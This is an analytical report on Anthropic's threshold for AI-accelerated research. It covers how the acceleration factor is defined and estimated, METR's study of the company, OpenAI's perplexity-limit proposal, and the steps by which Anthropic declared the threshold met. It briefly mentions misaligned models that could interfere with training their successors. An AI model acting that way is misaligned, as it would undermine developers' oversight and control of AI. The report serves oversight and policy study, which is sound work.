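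Anthropic has two partial answers. It can act when it expects a doubling, before the chips arrive. It also has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers models that could interfere with the training of their successors, regardless of the pace of research. The July wording defines acceleration better than April's, but it no longer provides an early warning. Anthropic could restore that warning by publishing its estimate of how much AI multiplies progress, even while the overall rate of progress stays flat.

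In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's August report placed its Opus models on the extrapolated line of its capability index and Mythos several months ahead of it. The company did not think AI had caused the jump to Mythos, but it did think AI was speeding up its research by less than double. Mowshowitz found that speedup hard to reconcile with the straight line unless progress was also getting harder, an explanation he thought was a stretch.

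### Estimating a rate that nobody observes

Anthropic can measure its past progress, but it has to estimate the rate expected without AI, because very little of its present work could serve as a sample. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. The figure still shows how much ordinary work now differs from work without AI.

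"Without AI" can also mean either that a company loses AI suddenly or that it never had it. If Anthropic switched off its models tomorrow, its engineers would face a vast body of code they had not written, and their habits and the company's staffing would still be suited to working with agents. A company that had never used AI would have hired differently and kept its code manageable. Suppose progress would be 0.3 of its present rate in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The acceleration factor would then be 3.3 or 1.7, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The second meaning seems closer to the policy's purpose, because the first counts the disruption of losing AI as part of AI's contribution.

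Inputs other than AI also change. A growing company has more researchers and chips, which raise the rate of progress it could reach without AI. The time needed to train new researchers lowers that rate, and the remaining problems may lower it further if they are harder than those already solved. No past year had today's combination of staff, hardware and unsolved problems.

The obvious experiment is to have some people work without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

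Coding tools have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is now only of historical interest. The gap between belief and measurement still matters because companies still rely on their staff's own estimates of uplift. It shows that even experienced people can get the direction of the effect wrong on work they know well. This does not mean that staff always exaggerate, and people who work with agents every day may judge them better.

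By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data from a follow-up study on how AI affects developers' speed. Some developers would not join because they would have to do about half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were likely to be the ones that AI helped most.

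Such a trial would be even harder for an AI company, because the rate of progress concerns whole models rather than tasks that take a developer hours. To observe its no-AI rate directly, Anthropic would have to stop a research group from using AI for long enough to develop a model, and give the group a fair share of its computing power. Few companies facing commercial competition would do that, and the researchers who volunteered would be an unusual group. Smaller trials can measure uplift on particular kinds of work, but someone would then have to estimate how much that uplift speeds up overall progress.

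### From uplift to progress

The formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt makes this conversion by assuming that extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. A stricter assumption is that part of each project consists of waiting for experiments to run, and that AI shortens only the rest:

speed-up of research = 1 ÷ (waiting share + working share ÷ uplift)

If researchers spend half of a project's calendar time waiting, a twelvefold uplift speeds up the project by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), or about 1.85. With that much waiting, no uplift can take the speed-up past two. The table compares two waiting shares with the Greenblatt formula.

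| Uplift | Half the time waiting | A fifth of the time waiting | Greenblatt formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| 6x | 1.7x | 3.0x | 2.7x |
| 12x | 1.85x | 3.75x | 3.9x |
| Unlimited | 2.0x | 5.0x | No limit |

The 6x and 12x rows roughly match what Anthropic's employees reported in 2026. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold uplift staff reported with the newest internal model was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, that doubling speeds up research by only about 8%. The Greenblatt formula puts the gain at about 46%, so the choice of formula matters as much as the accuracy of the survey.

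Neither formula is likely to be exactly right. The waiting formula is too pessimistic if AI helps researchers design smaller experiments or stop failing ones early, since the waiting share then shrinks. The Greenblatt formula is too optimistic at very high uplift, because ten thousand researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to stop further progress at Anthropic within a year, which favours the more optimistic columns. But METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

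These figures cover only software research. If software again accounts for half of baseline progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, a 1.85-fold software speed-up raises the overall rate of progress only about 1.4-fold. A twelvefold uplift could therefore put Anthropic well below its threshold or, with the Greenblatt formula, somewhat above it. This is a good reason for the policy to define the threshold by progress and treat uplift as supporting evidence.

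### How much of the doubling AI must cause

A doubled rate of progress meets the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof but a sensible one, because a company that waited for proof of the cause would probably act too late. The threshold includes no figure for how large a part counts as "substantial".

AI's share of a speed-up is partly a matter of convention, because the causes multiply. Suppose more staff and better hardware speed up progress by a factor of 1.2, and AI by a factor of 1.6. Together they speed it up by a factor of 1.92, an increase of 0.92 times the old rate. AI alone would have added 0.6, or 65% of that increase. But if we count staff and hardware first, AI adds the remaining 0.72, or 78%.

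The second percentage is close to METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of a speed-up to roughly twice the old pace. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't check it, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

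If the figures in the example were correct, progress would be 1.92 times the old rate, almost enough for the threshold. But because of its extra staff and hardware, the company would now be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate even without AI, so the acceleration factor relative to that no-AI rate is only 1.6. The larger the share of the speed-up that comes from causes other than AI, the higher the expected no-AI rate and the harder the threshold is to reach.

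Anthropic's policy does not say whether the expected no-AI rate includes today's staff and hardware or simply continues the old trend. If it includes them, any doubling of the rate must already be due to AI, and the separate condition on causes adds almost nothing. If it continues the old trend, the condition is needed to exclude a doubling due to hiring or new data centres. An assessor could defend either reading. With the figures above, the first gives 1.6 and the second 1.92, and only the second is close enough to two that a small revision could change whether the threshold is met.

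Better records would narrow the range. METR looked at headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents and staff accounts of who had contributed which improvements, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The remaining causes are harder to separate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

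### Stricter, looser or clearer

In its April and July edits, Anthropic replaced the dates 2018 to 2024 with two rates that it must estimate itself. The table applies three versions of the rule to the same four situations. It omits the conditions on causes and future trends, and is based on the assumption that the fastest past rate without AI equals the 2018–2024 average, which is 1.0.

| Situation | No-AI rate now | Actual rate | October 2024 rule | April 2026 rule | July 2026 rule |
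|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0x | 2.0x, crossed | 1.0x |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9x | 2.4x, crossed | 1.9x |
| The old pace would have continued | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0x, crossed | 2.0x, crossed | 2.0x, crossed |
| More staff and chips | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2x, crossed | 1.5x | 1.5x |

In every row, the July rule gives the lower of the other two results. It is therefore looser than either, because Anthropic can go further before it has to act. In practice it is looser than the table shows, because the fastest period without AI was presumably faster than the average. The condition about the future also became looser. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but since July the trend must seem likely to do so.

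For the case of steady progress, the July edit restores the answer that a fixed historical baseline would have given, so it isn't a retreat from the original idea. The April wording looks like the exception. The edit is also clearer about steady progress, and Anthropic describes that case openly in the changelog, where it also admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. The edit is no clearer about when AI's contributions become significant or what scale to use for measuring aggregate capabilities.

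Anthropic was less open about the April edit. In the changelog, it acknowledged that some of the changes to the threshold were substantive. On its website, however, it called the edit a minor update that did not significantly change the substance of the policy, and gave no reason for removing the dates. Readers who relied on the website would not have learned that the baseline had changed.

It is hard to tell how serious a crossing would be now that the baseline numbers are no longer published. Mowshowitz quotes the August Risk Report as calling a doubled rate a potential early warning. The greatest concern in the report is that AI-driven research could increase effective compute by between 10³ and 10¹⁰ times in a year. The bottom of that range, 1,000x, was the threshold in October 2024. It is about twice the baseline rate if post-training enhancements are counted, as Anthropic did then,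 and about three times the baseline rate if the baseline is the 9x of the present example. Without a published baseline, nobody outside the company can tell whether 1,000x would count as the early warning or as the outcome of greatest concern.

The timing also looks suspicious, because the July edit took effect one week before 15 July, the date up to which the August report covered Anthropic's models. The report found that they had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, but he is concerned about the practice of changing thresholds. He expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He thinks the standard for changing a rule should be much higher when a crossing may be near. He also expects developers to act if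 a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

There is no good evidence that the July edit changed the August result. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, which would probably have kept it below the April threshold too. Anthropic could have settled the question by reporting its acceleration factor under both wordings. It did not, but it did disclose the rule change in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on the updated threshold.

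Anthropic never promised to keep the rule unchanged. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the earlier versions were more binding. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

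Changing this threshold also changes when two other duties apply, and loosening it postpones both. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must send any heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model to an outside reviewer. Anthropic has also promised that if it has such a model, or is about to, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

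Anthropic was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's amended prospectus. In the same filing, the company admitted that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might again fail to do so.

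## How the choice of reference period changes the measured acceleration

Anthropic's threshold requires a doubled rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", but its policy does not specify a scale for measuring them. In practice the company tracks the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Even when two assessors use the same index and look at the same models, one can find that the rate of progress has doubled and the other that it has hardly changed, because they compare the current rate with the rates in different years.

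### One scale for models of different years

GPT-4 fails almost everything in the tests that separate the best models of 2026, and those models solve almost everything in the tests of 2023. An index connects the two through the models in between. The method behind the ECI, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced, treats each score as the result of a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

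expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 155, and *s* is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 130 solves half of the easy benchmark and under 1% of the hard one. A model at 160 solves over 99% of the easy benchmark and 73% of the hard one. Neither benchmark is good for comparing these two models. But a third model, at 140, solves 88% of the easy benchmark and 5% of the hard one, so its results show how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty.

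The zero point and unit of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean 23% more capability than a score of 130. The ratio of two slopes is more meaningful because it stays the same if Epoch picks other anchors, just as a day that warms twice as fast as another in Celsius also does so in Fahrenheit. The ratio would change if Epoch stretched one end of the scale more than the other.

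New results can also change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September 2026 data. The difference equals three to four weeks of progress at the current pace, so a developer that takes its baseline from an index should say which version it used.

An index can also help check older baselines. By combining capability scores with data on training compute, Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Anthropic's 2024 figures for algorithms and post-training enhancements multiplied to 8.4x. Using 6x instead would have lowered its baseline from 35x a year to about 25x.

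### Four baselines from one index

An index turns the acceleration factor into a simple division:

acceleration factor = points per year now ÷ points per year in the reference period

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the frontier advanced about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. The best score then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is 2.0 times the older rate and 1.07 times the newer one. A developer with a threshold of twice the reference rate would have reached it using the period before April 2024 as the reference, but would be far below it using the period after.

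Epoch AI's latest trend, which uses data as of 1 September 2026, divides the models differently and finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The table applies all four baselines to the same 16 points.

| Reference period | Points a year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
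| Frontier before April 2024 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Frontier after April 2024 | 15 | 1.07 |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 1.1 |

The two slower baselines differ partly because the earlier analysis goes back to December 2021, while the later one starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, which is a reason to leave them out. But starting with GPT-4 is also a problem, because it was far ahead of other models at the time. Claude 3 Opus took the record almost a year later with a gain of only 0.3 points. An assessor who used that year as the reference period would find an acceleration factor of nearly 50. Nobody is likely to propose this, but Google allows it by not giving dates for its "historical rates".

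The measured acceleration depends on the capability measure as well as the reference period. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024, while growth in the ECI sped up by 90% from April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore looked for a change of pace in four separate measures. This is better than relying on one, though the ECI and the time horizon share the weakness of mostly covering tasks with clear answers.

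An analyst who tries several dates for the change of pace and keeps the most striking result will exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, vary widely with the date chosen. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's system card, reports that placing the change at Claude Opus 4.5 raises the slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Placing it at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, raises the slope from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the difference comes from the later slope, which in the second case depends on very few models released within about two months. Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, which was only about one point above the old trend.

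It takes time to distinguish a lasting change from one strong model. Epoch's trend predicted a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model on 3 September 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is inside that interval, so it gives no sign of a new acceleration at the frontier. But the interval is so wide that if the frontier's pace had doubled in June 2026, new records would have stayed inside it until about the middle of November.

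### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

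Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained and ran its models, team surveys, counts of code changes and internal forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the two employees it worked with most closely were probably the best informed at the company about measuring acceleration. Working with them helped METR understand the data, but it also meant that METR relied on a few insiders for its information. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

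METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a study that helped other companies accelerate would add to the danger it measured. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take much of the result on trust.

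METR's main result, based on the AECI, is that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when the analysis is done in other ways.

Taking its other evidence into account, METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Some of METR's staff disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The evidence that Anthropic accelerated is fairly strong, but it is not precise enough to establish whether the pace more or less than doubled.

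Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth during the reference period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20% higher than its rate in those years, a measured acceleration factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that a computer can grade, and models may be improving more slowly at the messier tasks that make up much of a researcher's work.

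METR's view of what caused the acceleration also depends on the date. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. AI's share appears to have grown over the year, so an assessor should not apply the 80% to the whole period. AI still contributed mostly by helping researchers rather than by working on its own.

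The surveys add little to this. METR treated staff reports of twelvefold productivity as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering the polls. METR found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they would probably also be consistent with a factor of 1.5 or 3.

METR's result is somewhat more credible because it surprised the people who produced it. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

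### What the internal models added

METR's data included three unreleased models (Models 2, 3 and 4), which finished training between July and October 2026. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, to about 1.9.

The additional models matter more for the shape of the trend than for this small increase. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

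A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same for a while. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year and one model adds an extra 6. The company gains 20 points in the year that includes the jump, an apparent acceleration factor of about 1.4. The next year it gains 14 again, and the factor returns to 1. If the pace had changed for good, later models would keep rising further above the earlier trend. Telling the two apart requires results from models trained or released after the jump, which a company has months before the public does.

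Adding internal models can also mislead if an assessor adds them only to recent years. Suppose a company improves at a constant 14 points a year and releases each model three months after training. If the assessor dates old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, the newest will appear about 3.5 points too strong for its date. Over one year, this produces an acceleration factor of 1.25 even though the pace did not change. The solution is to date every model the same way and include internal models from the reference period. METR identified one older unreleased model, but it dates from 2022, before the reference period began in March 2024.

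### One company and the whole field

Anthropic's acceleration and the steady frontier can both be true even if the internal models are excluded, because the ECI frontier tracks only the best public model across all companies. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records in Epoch's reasoning trend, Google set two, and Anthropic set one, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

In late September 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead of the best OpenAI model when it was released. Between those dates, the frontier gained 12.5 points and Anthropic gained 15.6, so Anthropic was improving about a quarter faster than the frontier. Part of this was catching up. A company that is behind can copy known methods and hire people who have used them, but its progress will slow again once it catches up. If a rule measures a developer against its own past,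 someone has to investigate the causes of an acceleration to distinguish catching up from the start of a loop in which AI builds better AI.

Epoch's scores also show how unstable a single company's trend can be. Anthropic's public models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a span that roughly matches METR's reference period. The table gives the pace since Claude Sonnet 4.5 for three possible end points.

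| Last model included | Date | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 18.0 | 1.4 |

Twelve days account for the difference between a measured acceleration of 1.3 and one of 1.7. Fitting a line through all the models, as Epoch does for the frontier, would reduce this problem, but with only eight months of releases from one company, chance could still affect the result a lot.

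METR, too, found a smaller acceleration, of 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 figure partly reflects an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic's models may be less specialised in benchmarks than other companies' models, so a shared index may understate their capabilities. The two explanations imply opposite errors in the measurement, and an assessor would need to retest the older models to choose between them.

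METR's reference period begins at almost the same time as Epoch's faster period, so its factor of 1.9 measures a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024. If Anthropic's earlier pace was about 13 points a year, as its public models suggest, 1.9 times that pace is about 25 points a year, roughly three times the 8 points a year the frontier gained before April 2024. The comparison is rough because the AECI and the ECI are different scales and Anthropic is not the whole field. Still, a baseline that ended in early 2024, like the one in Anthropic's first acceleration rule, would probably have given a considerably higher factor than METR's.

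A frontier that advances at a steady rate can also hide an acceleration that is about to appear. Suppose the leading company gains 14 points a year and a rival 3 points behind gains 25. The frontier will rise by 14 points a year for about three months, until the rival overtakes, and then by 25 points a year, although neither company has changed its pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Regulators who watch only the public frontier could therefore learn of an acceleration late.

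### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

A lasting scale would need to measure models many years apart without new tests, give comparable results for different companies, and capture every kind of improvement that matters. The ECI meets the last requirement better than the first, because Epoch has to add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that meets the first requirement better than the last.

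The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, where lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be.

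He proposes that developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, combined with other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. People Matters reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in a later post and argued that the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Because this kind of limit is a level rather than a rate, it needs no reference period, like a limit on task length, and a company cannot get past it by taking smaller steps.

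Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers use different training data and test texts, so their results are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after the initial training, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, since no text is perfectly predictable.

Perplexity can miss large gains in capability, which is a serious weakness for measuring acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity values barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models gained 27 points on the ECI, mostly because they had learned to reason. An assessor who used 2023 to 2025 as the reference period for perplexity would find almost no baseline progress, and therefore an enormous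 acceleration in 2026. Pachocki describes a steep acceleration that year, but he attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

The measured acceleration also depends on the unknown floor. Suppose log-perplexity falls from 0.99 to 0.91, and later falls from 0.76 to 0.68 in the same amount of time. The pace is unchanged if log-perplexity is measured directly. But if the floor is 0.60, the first step removes about a fifth of the avoidable error and the second removes half of it, which is three times the progress on a logarithmic scale. With a floor of 0.30, it is about 1.6 times the progress. The same measurements can therefore give an acceleration factor of 1, 1.6 or 3.

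Comparisons can mislead even between models from one company. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If a new method divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. A value of 0.91 would become 1.01, worse than GPT-3.5, with no loss of ability. Measuring the loss per character would avoid this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

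The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Keeping the sample fixed makes models from different years comparable. Using private code helps keep the answers out of other training data, but outsiders cannot verify the results, as Infocom notes in relaying a TechCrunch report. Code is also a narrow sample, and Pachocki says it would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

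Other companies had not published comparable figures, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different developers' scores not directly comparable. An independent body could partly solve this by testing every developer's models on a varied, secret collection of texts and reporting the loss per character. Agreement would be harder to reach. Pachocki set no first limit, and he did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

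Perplexity is still worth reporting because it can reveal progress in initial training before it appears in a finished product. It would work best alongside a capability index and a few long projects. If perplexity improves quickly while the index continues on its earlier trend, a developer has an early reason to look for acceleration. If the index speeds up while perplexity is flat, the gains are coming from later stages of training, as OpenAI's did for most of 2023 to 2025.

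## How Anthropic's threshold came to be declared met

Anthropic assessed whether it had met its acceleration threshold at least five times between February and November 2026. Each time it found that it had not, until 10 November, when it told investors that it had. Over those nine months, the main evidence changed from a staff survey to a forecast, and the baseline from a junior researcher to progress without AI.

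### February: a survey about junior researchers

When Anthropic published its first Risk Report, its policy defined the threshold as a rate, two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. The argument about Opus 4.6 instead used a human worker as its baseline. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees about the work of entry-level researchers and made little use of the rate of progress.

METR reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk. METR objected to the report's neglect of acceleration before full automation, the size of the survey, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of the answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated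 R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take them into account, but still found the support inadequate.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. The lack of reports is fair evidence about a public model that many outside teams had tried, but much weaker evidence about acceleration inside Anthropic, which outsiders would not have seen.

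METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and more use of leading indicators, which change before benchmark scores do. Anthropic relied on such indicators in its next report.

### August: just under two

In Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, the baseline was now progress without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR gives the February rating as "very low", so the rating may have risen.

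Anthropic was also fairly confident that something other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, as Zinner notes, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. This affects the baseline, because the July rule also requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained without significant help from AI. Suppose hiring and new methods had already raised the pace to 1.4 times its earlier level for three model generations. The rule would then require 2.8 times the earlier pace. If Anthropic left that period out of its baseline, the rule would require 2.0 times the earlier pace.

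Anthropic expressed less certainty in the unredacted report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), drawing on METR's later review, recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could still plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the unredacted report.

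Anthropic could honestly have believed all of this. If it lowered the 1.97 figure to 1.8 because it suspected an overestimate, and put the standard error at 15%, it would have thought the threshold had not been crossed but still given about a one-in-four chance that the factor was above two.

The public wording was a poor summary of that position. A company progressing at 1.97 times the baseline rate falls about eleven days short of two years' progress in a year, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. The report also described the models of 15 July, a month before publication. If the factor was doubling every year, it would have risen from 1.97 to 2 in about eight days, three weeks before the report came out. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, since they needed to know that the estimate was too close to the threshold to tell which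 side it was on.

### The September card and METR's review

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and still did not treat the threshold as crossed. According to Mowshowitz, the model's system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That was compatible with the August estimate and did not rule out a doubling.

The same month, Anthropic published the index in which Claude "led" 26% of its AI research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Neither figure measures how much AI accelerates research. If the 26% took no human time, output per researcher would rise about 1.35-fold, but the index doesn't measure how much the collaborative work would add.

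On 5 November METR published its review of the August report, having used the private version and much other internal data. It found that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. These findings are consistent, because a company should cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low. If it crossed the threshold only once the risk was high, the safeguards would come too late.

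"Plausible" did not mean "probable" here, since Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, based on her reading of METR's wider assessment and Anthropic's policy. She was writing in the autumn, with several more months of evidence, so she could still agree with her colleagues about July.

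The review appeared twelve weeks after the report. In August, Mowshowitz had pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not. He also complained that Anthropic conceded objections at several points in the report without changing its conclusions. METR found much the same problem in the section on automated research, because the private text left open the possibility of the threshold being crossed, which readers of the public text would have thought unlikely.

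### Met by the company, but by no named model

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies have a reason to keep their warnings up to date. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and an amended one, with third-quarter results, to 2 November. The second amendment followed on 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that this amendment set a price range for an offering of up to $64.4 billion.

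Zinner compared one paragraph across the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and announced that it had met the threshold. One day earlier, it had reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in the system card released with that model.

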